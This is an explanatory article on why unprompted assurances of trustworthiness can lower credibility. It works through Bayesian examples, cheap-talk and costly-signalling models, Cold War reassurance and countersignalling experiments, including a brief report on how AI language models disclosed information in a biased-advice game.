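# Why Unprompted Assurances of Trustworthiness Can Lower Credibility

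## What an unprompted assurance is and how it can count as evidence

An assurance is a statement that the speaker deserves trust, made so that the listener will rely on them. People and organisations often give assurances of their honesty, safety or reliability in sales talk, job interviews, political speeches and company brochures. They hope to gain trust this way, but sometimes they lose it. Suppose a buyer is looking over a used car and the seller says, before either of them has mentioned the price, "I would never cheat you." The buyer now knows that this seller chose to say this at this moment. It is not obvious whether that should make the buyer more confident, less confident or neither.

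An assurance is unprompted if nobody has asked for it and nobody has made an accusation. This depends on what others have said, not on what the speaker suspects they think. If a customer asks a car dealer only about the mileage and the dealer replies "I'm one of the honest ones", the assurance is unprompted, even if the dealer knows that customers are wary of car dealers. If the customer had asked "Can I trust you?", the same reply would have been prompted.

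Trustworthiness is how reliable a party is, and credibility is how reliable listeners take it to be. The entry *Trust* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise treats trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. On that account, a trustworthy person is at least competent and willing to do what others trust them to do. Philosophers disagree about whether the person must also have the right motive, such as goodwill towards whoever is trusting them, but a car buyer doesn't need to settle that dispute. It matters more that people usually trust someone to do a particular thing, so a mechanic can be trustworthy about repairing brakes but not about meeting deadlines.

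### Assurances and similar statements

"I am honest" is an assurance of character. It describes the speaker, and it is already true or false when the speaker says it. According to the entry *Speech Acts* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an assertion characteristically aims to describe how things are, while a promise characteristically aims to commit the speaker to a future course of action. People can promise only what lies in the future and within their control. Saying "I am honest" doesn't make the speaker honest, but saying "I promise to meet you tomorrow" does make a promise, even if the speaker has no intention of turning up.

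A promise also creates an obligation, which the speaker takes on voluntarily and owes to the person who received the promise, not to people in general, as the encyclopedia's entry *Promises* (2008) explains. That person can later point to the day the speaker broke it. A listener can't do this with "I am honest", so a seller who has painted over the rust can keep saying it for years and half believe it.

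The seller's "I would never cheat you" falls somewhere between a promise and an assurance of character. On its face it describes the seller's character, but a buyer could fairly hear it as a promise not to cheat in this sale. Philosophers of language would say that the content of a sentence does not settle its force. One of their stock examples is "You'll be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, a command or a threat. A rough test is to ask what would count as a breach. The harder that is to answer, the closer the statement is to an assurance of character.

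A denial responds to an accusation. If a car buyer has just suggested that the seller wound back the odometer, "I did not wind back the odometer" is a denial. The same statement is an oddly specific unprompted assurance if the seller makes it when nobody has suggested any such thing.

A seller who hands over the service records is making a disclosure, which the buyer can check by ringing the garage and comparing the dates. Economists study such cases as persuasion games, which *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes as sellers giving buyers verifiable information to influence what they do. If buyers know that every seller has records, the sellers with the best ones will show them, and buyers will mark down those who stay silent. The next-best sellers then have a reason to show theirs, and this continues until only the worst hold back. The process can fail if some sellers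 have no records, because sellers with bad records can then claim to have none. Saying "I am honest" doesn't start this process, because it gives the buyer nothing to check.

Finally, a certificate comes from a third party, such as an independent garage that has inspected the car. The buyer then has to judge whether to trust the garage. One of the questions Dranove and Jin review in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* is whether certifiers report accurately and without bias.

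### How saying so can be evidence

A seller's assurance is evidence about the seller's type, that is, whether the seller is trustworthy or untrustworthy, if one type offers it more often than the other. Bayes' rule gives the weight of that evidence. Both types can offer assurances, and both have a motive to. As *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2013) points out, a party gains when others trust it, whatever its type, so both honest and dishonest parties want to appear honest. But the two types may still offer assurances at different rates.

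The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. In the form given in the entry *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it comes to this:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of an assurance is the probability that a trustworthy speaker would give it, divided by the probability that an untrustworthy speaker would. A ratio above 1 raises trust, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. What the assurance says affects trust only through these two probabilities, so a statement in the speaker's favour can lower trust in the speaker.

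In an invented market of 1,000 sellers, 700 are trustworthy and 300 are not, so a buyer who knows only this should put the chance that a given seller is trustworthy at 70%. If 20% of the trustworthy sellers and 50% of the untrustworthy ones volunteer an assurance, then 140 trustworthy sellers and 150 untrustworthy ones do so. The chance that a seller who volunteers an assurance is trustworthy is therefore 140/290, or about 48%.

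Using odds gives the same result. The prior odds are 700 to 300, or about 2.33, and the likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.50 = 0.4. Multiplying them gives odds of about 0.93, which is a probability of about 48%.

Of the 710 sellers who say nothing, 560 are trustworthy and 150 are not, so the chance that a silent seller is trustworthy is 560/710, or about 79%. The seller's silence has raised the buyer's trust by nine percentage points, although the buyer probably wouldn't notice.

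The two results have to balance. The buyer meets an assurance 29% of the time and silence 71% of the time, and

0.29 × 48.3% + 0.71 × 78.9% = 14% + 56% = 70%,

which is where the buyer started. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gives this general fact its name: before the evidence comes in, the average of the beliefs one might end up with must equal the belief one holds now. Yudkowsky's illustration is Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described the reasoning of their judges. If the woman had led an evil life, she was guilty. If she had led a good life, that also proved her guilt, since witches take care to seem virtuous. The judges could not have been right on both counts. In the same way, a buyer who holds "I would never cheat you" against a seller is committed to thinking a little better of the sellers who do not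 say it.

How much better depends on how common assurances are. The table keeps the prior at 70% and changes only the two rates.

| Trustworthy sellers who volunteer an assurance | Untrustworthy sellers who do | Likelihood ratio | Trust after an assurance | Trust after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 48% | 79% |
| 2% | 5% | 0.4 | 48% | 71% |
| 30% | 30% | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 85% | 59% |

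If only 2% of trustworthy sellers and 5% of untrustworthy ones offer assurances, hearing one lowers the buyer's confidence in the seller as much as before, because the ratio is the same, but silence raises it by less than one percentage point. If both kinds of seller offer assurances equally often, the buyer learns nothing from hearing one or not hearing one. If trustworthy sellers offer them more often, an assurance raises the buyer's confidence and silence lowers it. So the arithmetic alone gives no reason to distrust people who vouch for themselves, because the effect depends on how often each kind of seller actually does so.

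The effect of an assurance also depends on how much the buyer already trusts the seller. With a likelihood ratio of 0.4, trust that starts at 95% drops only to about 88%, while the same assurance could lead the buyer to distrust a stranger.

In the first version of the example, 140 trustworthy sellers truthfully assure the buyer that they are trustworthy, and the buyer's trust in each falls by 22 points. The buyer has reasoned correctly but ends up further from the truth about each of them. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014) shows that such reasoning still moves belief towards the truth on average. In its example, Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded. If it is loaded, a single throw will probably still lower her estimate, to about 9.6%, but her average estimate over all the throws that a loaded die might produce is slightly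 above 10%. Similarly, averaged over assurance and silence, the car buyer's trust comes to about 73% for trustworthy sellers and about 64% for untrustworthy ones, so correct reasoning moves belief in the right direction for each group, though not for each person.

### Two questions that need separate answers

The example supplied the rates, but real buyers have to guess them and can guess wrong. Whether speakers who give assurances are less trustworthy than those who don't is therefore a separate question from whether listeners trust a speaker less after an assurance. In the example, speakers who give assurances are less trustworthy (48% compared with 79%). Listeners' trust depends on what they believe about the rates, and perhaps also on reactions, such as irritation, that have little to do with inference.

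Either answer can be yes while the other is no. Suppose that 20% of honest sellers and 50% of dishonest sellers give assurances, but the buyer has the two rates reversed. The buyer's trust then rises to 85% when it should fall to 48%, and dishonest sellers benefit from their assurances. Or suppose that both rates are 30%, but the buyer believes they are 20% and 50%. Trust then falls to 48%, although sellers who give assurances are exactly as trustworthy as the rest. In this second case, the rule "never trust a man who says 'trust me'" has no basis, and honest sellers who give assurances lose trust they deserve.

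Studying how listeners react to an unprompted assurance requires a different design from studying what kind of people give one. To study listeners' reactions, a researcher can have the same speaker give an assurance in one version of a conversation and leave it out of another, then compare the listeners' ratings. This doesn't show what kind of people choose to give assurances, because the researcher has decided who gives one. To learn that, a researcher has to let speakers choose and then observe how they behave.

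What people say they distrust is a poor guide to what they actually distrust. In a survey of 58 countries, researchers asked 20 men and 20 women in each how they could tell when people were lying, and 64% answered that liars avert their gaze. Yet liars and truth tellers have similar patterns of gaze, according to the meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) that Vrij and Fisher (2020) cite in *Unraveling the Misconception About Deception and Nervous Behavior*. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) pooled studies of the judgements that people actually make. They found that eye contact correlated only weakly with whether observers judged someone to be lying (−0.15), while an impression of incompetence correlated much more strongly (0.59). People rarely relied on the wrong cues, and their accuracy was poor mainly because liars' behaviour offers so few clues.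 Someone who claims to be put off by "trust me" may therefore still trust the person who says it.

### Five views of what an assurance tells a listener

On one view, an assurance tells the listener nothing because it is cheap talk, a message that costs nothing, binds nobody and cannot be checked. A three-year guarantee, by contrast, is a costly signal, because a dealer in bad cars could not afford to offer one. Others think assurances come mostly from people who need them, since people who expect others to think well of them can leave them out, which economists call countersignalling. An assurance may also bring cheating to mind, so that the buyer begins to wonder about something that had not come up. Or the buyer may notice that the seller is trying to persuade, and become more guarded. On the remaining view, which favours the seller, people who give their word tend to feel bound by it,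 so giving it makes them more reliable.

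## The view that an assurance is empty unless it costs something

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid gave a short version of this view in 1785, in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man*. If people doubt a man's honesty, Reid wrote, "it would be ridiculous to refer it to the man's own word". He made the remark in passing, in the sixth essay's chapter on truths that people accept without proof, to illustrate his argument that nobody can prove by reasoning that reasoning is reliable. Anyone who follows such a proof is already relying on reason. Descartes had argued that God is no deceiver and so would not have given people deceptive faculties. Reid replied that Descartes had used those same faculties to reach the conclusion.

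Philosophers now call this epistemic circularity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, William Alston first used the term for arguments that defend a source of belief with premises drawn from that source. A car buyer who reasons "the seller says they are honest, so they are honest" must also assume that what the seller says is true, which is more or less what the buyer wanted to find out. Elsewhere in the same essay Reid says that a witness "pledges his veracity for what he affirms". A seller who says "the clutch is new" pledges their truthfulness as security for a claim about the clutch, while one who says "I am honest" pledges it as security for the claim that they are truthful.

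Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, argues that there is mostly nothing uniquely wrong with vouching for oneself. In Barnett's example, Raymond visits an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer every question incorrectly, and fools answer at random. He asks a stranger "Are you a knight?" and believes the answer, "yes". On Barnett's account, Raymond's mistake is to trust a source that he has no reason to think reliable, and he would have made the same mistake by believing the stranger's directions to the harbour. If that is right, a buyer who has no reason to trust the seller's claim to be honest has no reason to trust what the seller says about the clutch either.

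Many philosophers disagree, because they think people may believe strangers on ordinary matters without checking. Most of them still don't want to allow a buyer who believes ten of a seller's statements about a car to count them as ten truths and conclude that the seller is honest, so they have to explain what is wrong with that reasoning.

Either way, the buyer can still treat the fact that the seller spoke as evidence, even though the circularity stops the buyer from taking the seller's word. Suppose that knights, knaves and fools are equally common on Raymond's island. When asked whether they are knights, knights truthfully say yes, knaves falsely say yes, and fools say yes half the time. The chance that a stranger who says yes is a knight is therefore 1/2.5, or 40%, up from 33%. Raymond can work this out without believing the stranger. The answer rules out some of the fools but doesn't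 help him tell knights from knaves.

So the buyer needs to know who would say "I am honest". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the natural reply in its account of Reid's remark, which is that the man would say he was honest whether or not he was. Game theory gives one reason why people would behave this way.

### Why both types say the same thing

In game theory, a sender knows something and sends a message, and a receiver hears it and acts. In the earlier market of 700 honest and 300 dishonest sellers, suppose a buyer's trust is worth 10 to either type of seller and saying "I am honest" costs nothing. Buyers are cautious and won't rely on a seller who is only 70% likely to be honest.

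Suppose buyers start to trust sellers who say "I am honest". Every seller, honest or dishonest, will then say it to gain 10. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so hearing the claim leaves a buyer's confidence in the seller's honesty at 70%, and buyers who notice this will stop paying attention to it.

The market then settles into an equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs in which no party gains by changing its own behaviour and the beliefs fit what the parties do. Buyers ignore assurances, and honest and dishonest sellers give them equally often. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, whether the sellers all say "I am honest", all say nothing, or each decide at random. A seller can't gain by choosing different words while buyers ignore them, and buyers have no reason to pay attention because the words don't indicate who is honest.

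The argument depends on honest and dishonest sellers wanting the same thing from the buyer. The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin asked in their survey *Cheap Talk* (1996) when listeners can believe costless messages. They call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true but not when it is false. Suppose a dealer has an estate car and a two-seater for sale, earns the same on each, and must take back any car that doesn't suit. The buyer can believe "you'd be better off with the estate", because a dealer who thought otherwise would have no reason to say it. "I am honest" fails this test, since a dishonest seller wants the buyer to believe it at least as much as an honest one does.

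Farrell and Rabin also discuss self-committing messages, which give a speaker who expects to be believed a reason to act on them. If two friends have lost each other in a crowd and one texts "I'll be at the north gate", that friend now has every reason to go there. A harder case is two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch rabbits alone. "I'll hunt the stag" is self-committing. But suppose that rabbits are easier to catch when the other hunter is after the stag. A hunter who means to catch rabbits then also wants the other to believe the message, so the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that the listener learns nothing from it. Farrell and Rabin saw the force of this argument but suspected that talking would help the hunters anyway. "I am honest" isn't even self-committing, because it isn't about anything the speaker is going to do.

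### When interests partly overlap

Most people who give advice fall between the dealer who wants to sell the right car and the one who wants to be trusted no matter what. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model of them. It shows that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's will, in equilibrium, reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Under further assumptions, the message can be more informative the closer their interests are.

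In the usual textbook case, a mechanic inspects a car and learns how much work it needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The owner decides how much work to pay for and wants to match the need exactly. The mechanic wants the owner to pay for 0.12 more than the car needs, but no more than that, because an absurd bill would drive the owner away. Each party's loss is the square of the distance between the work done and the amount that party wants.

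The mechanic can't credibly report the exact figure. If the owner took it at face value, the mechanic would add 0.12. If the owner then subtracted 0.12, the mechanic would have a reason to add more. But the mechanic can credibly say "it's a small job" or "it's a big job", provided the cutoff between the two is in the right place.

Call that line *t*. On hearing "small", the owner knows that the need is somewhere between 0 and *t* and does best to pay for the midpoint, *t*/2. On hearing "big", the owner pays for (1 + *t*)/2. A mechanic whose car falls exactly on the line must be indifferent between the two messages, so the amount that this mechanic wants has to lie halfway between the owner's two responses:

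*t* + 0.12 = ½ [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2] = ¼ + *t*/2

This gives *t* = 0.26. The owner pays for 0.13 after "small" and 0.63 after "big". If the car needs 0.20, the mechanic wants 0.32, which is closer to 0.13 than to 0.63, and says "small". If it needs 0.30, the mechanic wants 0.42, which is closer to 0.63, and says "big". In both cases the mechanic does best by telling the truth. The line falls well below the middle of the scale because the mechanic leans towards "big", so that message is believable only if it covers a wide range.

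No set of three messages would work. Each range has to be longer than the one below it by four times the mechanic's bias, here 0.48, so three ranges would need a scale at least 1.44 long. The table shows how the number of ranges falls as the bias grows. The figures for biases up to 0.12 come from *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), and the last row follows from the same formulas.

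| Sender's bias | Most ranges a message can distinguish | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

With only one range, the message carries no information, and the owner always pays for a repair at the midpoint of the scale. This is called babbling, and it is a possible equilibrium at every bias, however small. A seller who says "I am honest" belongs in the bottom row because every seller wants as much trust as possible, whereas the mechanic wants a bigger job when the car needs one.

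The mechanic is also worse off for not being believable. At a bias of 0.12, the mechanic's average loss is 0.050, compared with 0.014 if the owner could see what the car needed. The mechanic would therefore give up the chance to exaggerate if they could show the owner that they had.

Real senders tend to reveal more than the theory predicts. In the laboratory experiments that Hasani Balyani and colleagues review, people told the receiver less as the two sides' interests diverged, but often more than in the most informative equilibrium. The same researchers tested eight AI language models as senders and collected nearly 40,000 messages. Most of the models gave the true figure plus their own bias, rather than babbling or reporting a range. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true figure. On a scale where 0 is babbling and 1 is full disclosure, messages at a bias of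 0.12 scored about 0.82, compared with 0.18 in equilibrium. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

This is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks. The receiver in the experiment was a statistical procedure fitted to the messages after the models had sent them. It therefore corrected for the exaggeration, and the models lost less by revealing everything than they would have by being vague. The laboratory results with people are a bigger problem for the view. If some people dislike lying, words can be informative without any bond or fine. Navin Kartik models this possibility in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*.

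### Paying to be believed

An honest seller whose word isn't enough may be able to earn belief by doing something that a dishonest seller would find too expensive to copy. The economist Michael Spence explained how this works in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education as the example.

Suppose a seller can leave a bond of 16 with a solicitor and will lose it if the buyer shows within a year that the seller misdescribed the car. Dishonest sellers lose the bond three times out of four, so posting it costs them 12 on average. Honest sellers sometimes overlook a fault and lose the bond one time in four, which costs them 4 on average. A buyer's trust is still worth 10 to either type, and buyers trust only sellers who post the bond.

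| | Posts the bond | Doesn't post it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest seller | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0 |
| Dishonest seller | 10 − 12 = −2 | 0 |

Only honest sellers gain by posting the bond, so buyers are right to trust only sellers who post one, and nobody has a reason to change. A buyer who was 70% sure that a seller was honest can become certain on seeing the solicitor's receipt for the bond, without any assurance from the seller.

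The bond works only when trust is worth more than 4 and less than 12. If trust were worth 3, even honest sellers wouldn't post it. If trust were worth 15, a dishonest seller would still gain 3 by posting it, and buyers could no longer use it to tell the two types apart. A certificate that is too easy to obtain has the same defect.

An assurance can also be expensive and still be empty. *Signalling* (Rasmusen, 2005) distinguishes costly signals from "expensive talk", which costs honest and dishonest senders the same. Suppose being trusted is worth 10 to both kinds of seller, and a full-page advertisement saying "We are honest" costs 6. Both gain 4 by placing it, so both do. At a price of 11, neither does. No price will make only the honest sellers advertise unless they have more to gain from being trusted, for instance because satisfied customers come back.

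A suitable cost also does not guarantee that the signal will work. In Rasmusen's version of Spence's model, half of all workers produce 2 and the other half 5.5. A degree adds nothing to what they produce, but it costs the less able 4 and the more able about 1.45. If employers pay graduates 5.5 and everyone else 2, studying leaves a less able worker with 1.5 and a more able worker with about 4.05, so only the more able are better off studying. The two types separate, as they do with the bond.

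But in another equilibrium, nobody studies, employers pay everyone the average of 3.75, and they would treat a degree as no evidence of ability. Many game theorists find this equilibrium unconvincing. A less able worker could never do better than 3.75 by studying, even if the degree fooled every employer, while a more able one could. An employer who met a graduate should therefore infer that the graduate is more able. This is a good argument about careful reasoners, but buyers who have never thought about what a bond costs a cheat may not make this kind of inference.

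Signalling also has a price even when it works. Each honest seller pays 4 for trust that they deserved in the first place.

### Reassuring a rival state

Governments face the car buyer's problem when a rival says it wants peace, because a state planning an attack would say the same. In June 1982 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev pledged that his country would not use nuclear weapons first. Western governments gave the pledge little weight. It removed no missiles, and nobody could have checked it before a war began.

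The political scientist Andrew Kydd applied the logic of costly signals to this problem, most fully in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his account, a trustworthy state prefers to cooperate if the other side does, while an untrustworthy one would rather take advantage. To reassure a rival, a state has to make a concession small enough that a trustworthy state would risk it but large enough that an untrustworthy one would not. Pulling back tank divisions leaves either kind of state less well defended, but a state that was planning an invasion also loses the chance to carry it out. In terms of the bond, the withdrawal might cost the trustworthy state 4 and the untrustworthy one 12.

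However, the aggressor may value trust more, since a rival that has lowered its guard is easier to attack. A concession that would distinguish the two types if both valued trust at 10 may fail if the aggressor values it at 15. A state that makes a much bigger concession to allow for this may leave itself open to attack if it has misjudged the rival.

Kydd's main modern case is the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev, whose concessions varied widely in how much an aggressor would have had to give up to make them. At the end of July 1985, Gorbachev announced a halt to nuclear tests. American officials replied that the Soviet Union had just finished a round of testing, so it gave up little by stopping. It resumed testing in 1987. The Soviet Union gave up more in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987, agreeing to destroy more than 1,800 missiles, about twice as many as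 the United States, and to let American inspectors watch. It still had thousands of other warheads, many of which could reach Western Europe.

In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Western planners had long feared those divisions because they would have led a surprise attack. In 1989 the Soviet Union let communist governments fall across Eastern Europe, giving up the territory from which it would have launched such an attack. It could have rebuilt missiles, but it had little hope of regaining its allies without a war. Kydd argues that acts like these persuaded Western leaders because an expansionist Soviet Union would not have carried them out.

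Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), put more weight on economic decline. By the late 1980s the Soviet Union could hardly afford its army or its allies. If so, any Soviet leader would have given up little by cutting them, and even an expansionist might have done it to gain a breathing space. In the bond example, this is like lowering the dishonest seller's cost from 12 to 8. This is a serious objection to reading the concessions as proof of good intentions, but it fits the view that an assurance is empty unless it costs something, because Brooks and Wohlforth disagree with Kydd about how much the Soviet Union gave up. A rival with fewer tanks near the border is also less dangerous, whatever its reasons for moving them.

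In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo uses records of what American decision-makers said and read to argue that they didn't weigh signals by their cost in the way the theory requires. President Ronald Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz relied heavily on their impressions from meeting Gorbachev, while intelligence analysts concentrated on Soviet military capabilities.

The timing gives this some support. In Moscow in May 1988, six months before Gorbachev announced the troop cuts, Reagan said that calling the Soviet Union an evil empire belonged to "another era". In January 1989, six weeks after the announcement, the new national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said that the Cold War was not over. Reagan had changed his view before the Soviets made the concessions that gave up the most, while Scowcroft remained unconvinced after the first of them. Conversation is cheap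 talk, yet it seems to have moved Reagan. But the missile treaty had already been signed and Soviet troops had begun to leave Afghanistan, so it is hard to say how much the conversations would have achieved on their own.

### Why this view can't explain a loss of trust

If an assurance is cheap talk, a buyer who hears one should trust the seller exactly as much as before, so this view gives the buyer no reason to trust the seller less.

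Suppose that saying "I am honest" lowers a buyer's trust in a seller from 70% to 48%, as in the earlier example. This can happen only if dishonest sellers say it more often than honest ones. But any seller can stay silent, and in that example buyers' trust in a silent seller is 79%. If honest and dishonest sellers want trust equally and know how buyers will react, both will stop giving the assurance, and buyers will have no assurances left to hold against anyone.

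One theoretical exception is a market where every seller stays silent because buyers would think badly of anyone who gave an assurance. Since nobody gives one, nothing proves the buyers wrong. That could explain why sellers avoid a phrase, but not why buyers who hear it all the time would distrust the people who use it.

On this view, an assurance alone doesn't affect credibility, even in a market where honest sellers post bonds. Buyers there will distrust a seller who says "I am honest" but posts no bond just as much as one who says nothing and posts no bond, so the missing bond causes the distrust. If assurances themselves lower credibility, then either speakers misjudge how listeners will take them, or trustworthy and untrustworthy speakers don't have the same reasons to keep quiet.

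## The view that assurances come from those who need them

Trustworthy sellers have a reason to keep quiet about their honesty if they expect buyers to think well of them anyway. A garage that has served the same town for forty years gains little by saying it is honest, while one that opened last month may gain a lot. A buyer who notices this can take an assurance as a sign that the seller is worried the buyer would otherwise distrust them.

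Countersignalling, or keeping quiet out of confidence, also happens outside selling. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) point out in *Too cool for school?* that the newly rich flaunt their wealth while the old rich look down on such displays, and that average students answer a teacher's easy questions while the best students are embarrassed to.

### Why the best applicants keep quiet

In Spence's account of education, the most able workers send the signal. Feltovich and colleagues showed that the most able may instead stay silent if receivers have some information of their own and senders don't know exactly what it is.

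Their example is a job applicant deciding whether to mention good school grades. Each applicant is a High, Medium or Low, worth 900, 700 or 400 to an employer, and there are as many Highs as Lows. Only Highs and Mediums have good grades. The interviewer will also hear from the applicant's former boss, who always recommends Highs, recommends Mediums half the time and never recommends Lows. Applicants have to decide before they know what the boss will say, and the employer pays them what it thinks they are worth.

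Suppose only Mediums mention their grades, and interviewers know this. A Medium who mentions them gets 700. A Medium who says nothing looks like a High after a good recommendation and like a Low after a bad one, and so gets 650 on average. Highs can count on a good recommendation, so they get 900 by saying nothing and would get only 700 if they mentioned their grades.

| | Mentions good grades | Says nothing |
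|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 900 |
| Medium | 700 | 650 |
| Low | 700, less the cost of lying | 400 |

Nobody has a reason to change, provided that lying costs Lows at least 300, for instance through the risk that the employer finds out.

A less reliable recommendation would also work. If the boss wrongly criticises a quarter of Highs and wrongly praises a quarter of Lows, interviewers will value a silent applicant at 775 after a good recommendation and 525 after a bad one. Highs then expect about 713 from silence, which is still slightly more than 700.

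In the original version, an interviewer who has heard a good recommendation rates a silent applicant at 900 and one who mentions good grades at 700. An interviewer who has heard a bad recommendation rates the silent applicant at 400 and the one who mentions good grades at 700. So the same remark lowers the applicant's credibility with one interviewer and raises it with the other, and both interviewers have reasoned correctly.

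People who speak up can still be better, on average, than people who don't. In this example they are slightly better, since the silent applicants are worth 650 on average. If there were two Highs for every Low, the silent applicants would average about 733 and the speakers would be worse, even though each applicant's reasons for speaking or keeping quiet would be unchanged. An interviewer who knows nothing else about an applicant therefore needs to know what share of the silent applicants are Lows to judge whether speaking up is a bad sign.

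*Signalling with Career Concerns* (Chung and Eső, 2007) presents a later model in which the quieter group is always better on average. A manager with a new drug can test it in-house or pay university researchers for a more revealing test. Under some conditions, the most and least confident managers both test in-house, while middling ones go to the university. The in-house test teaches the manager less about whether to continue with the drug, so hardly anyone would choose it unless investors thought better of those who did. People who leave out an assurance lose no such information, so the result doesn't apply to them.

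### Can people learn to countersignal?

Feltovich and colleagues tested this in the autumn of 1995 on students at the University of Pittsburgh. Each session had 16 players, with four Highs, eight Mediums and four Lows in each round. Players chose a good or a bad grade and then broke a seal to see whether they had passed a test. A computer played the employers and paid each player the average worth of everyone with the same grade and test result. A good grade cost Lows 350 and Mediums 25, but it earned Highs a bonus of 25, so Highs had to give up the bonus to countersignal.

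In four sessions, everyone had a 50% chance of passing the test, and the theory predicts that Highs will choose good grades. In the other four, Highs always passed, Lows always failed and Mediums passed half the time, and the theory predicts that Highs will choose bad grades.

| Chose a good grade | Coin-toss test, rounds 1–3 | Coin-toss test, rounds 10–12 | Informative test, rounds 1–3 | Informative test, rounds 10–12 |
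|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highs | 98% | 95% | 98% | 56% |
| Mediums | 77% | 95% | 80% | 75% |
| Lows | 25% | 23% | 13% | 4% |

Highs at first chose good grades in both versions, but many learned to stop when the test was informative. By the twelfth round, only 7 of 16 Highs chose a good grade in the informative-test sessions, compared with 11 of 12 in the coin-toss sessions. Highs might have learned faster if the Mediums had chosen good grades more consistently. While the other Highs were still choosing good grades, a High gained from choosing a bad grade only if at least seven of the eight Mediums chose good ones, which happened in 18 of 48 rounds.

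The experiment gives the theory modest support. Highs chose good grades less often when the test was informative, and the difference was statistically significant in the last three rounds. But Mediums and Lows also chose good grades less often, which the theory doesn't predict, and the gap between Highs and Mediums in the informative-test sessions fell just short of significance (p = 0.06 on the most favourable statistical test). Because a computer played the employers, the experiment shows that people can learn to countersignal, but not that listeners think better of those who do.

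### How good news can make the speaker look worse

A firm can also look weak by announcing good news too quickly, even when the news is true and easy to check. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2005) credits Siew Hong Teoh and Chuan Yang Hwang (1991) with the first formal model of this. In that model, a firm with good earnings news can announce it now or let it come out later. A firm that waits looks worse for a while. A strong firm can accept this because it will probably have more good news later, but a weak firm may not, so investors eventually learn to tell them apart.

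*False Modesty* deals with news that may never come out if the sender withholds it. Its example is a lecturer deciding whether to tell a student that she has a doctorate. Lecturers' quality, *q*, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those above some cutoff have doctorates and can prove it, but they can't prove exactly how good they are. The student also forms an impression of the lecturer, which is favourable with probability *q*. Each lecturer wants the student to rate her quality as highly as possible.

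Suppose that no lecturer ever mentions a doctorate, so the student has only the impression to go on. Better lecturers make favourable impressions more often, and by Bayes' rule the student's estimate is 2/3 after a favourable impression and 1/3 after an unfavourable one. A lecturer of quality *q* therefore expects an estimate of

*q* × 2/3 + (1 − *q*) × 1/3 = 1/3 + *q*/3.

If the cutoff is 1/3, the weakest lecturer with a doctorate expects 1/3 + 1/9 = 4/9 from staying silent, and the best expects 2/3.

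If a lecturer unexpectedly mentions her doctorate, the student has to infer what kind of lecturer would do that. The weakest lecturer with a doctorate would gain from speaking if the student's resulting estimate of her were above 4/9, but the best would gain only if it were above 2/3. If the estimate were 1/2, for example, only lecturers below 1/2 would want to speak. Since the weakest lecturer would gain from the widest range of reactions, the student has reason to suspect that the speaker is the weakest. Game theorists call a formal version of this reasoning D1.

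A student who follows this view will put a lecturer who mentions a doctorate at 1/3. Even the weakest lecturer with a doctorate can expect 4/9 by staying silent, so nobody mentions one, and the student never finds out whether the suspicion was fair.

With the cutoff at *c*, the weakest lecturer with a doctorate prefers silence as long as

*c* < 1/3 + *c*/3, which means *c* < 1/2.

So silence can last if more than half of lecturers have doctorates. But if the cutoff for a doctorate is 0.6, even the most suspicious student will rate a lecturer who mentions one at 0.6. The weakest lecturer with a doctorate expects a rating of only 0.53 if she stays silent, so she mentions it.

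This argument depends on the student's own impression. Without it, every lecturer would expect the student's estimate to be 1/2 if they said nothing, so the weakest would have no more reason to speak than the best. The student would then put anyone who mentioned a doctorate at 2/3, the average for lecturers who have one, and every lecturer with a doctorate would mention it.

Silence is also harder to sustain when people expect little of a lecturer, because a doctorate is then better news and mentioning it is less suspicious. In Harbaugh and To (2018), a later version of *False Modesty*, the cutoff below which silence can last falls from 1/2 to 1/3 if weak lecturers are more common than strong ones.

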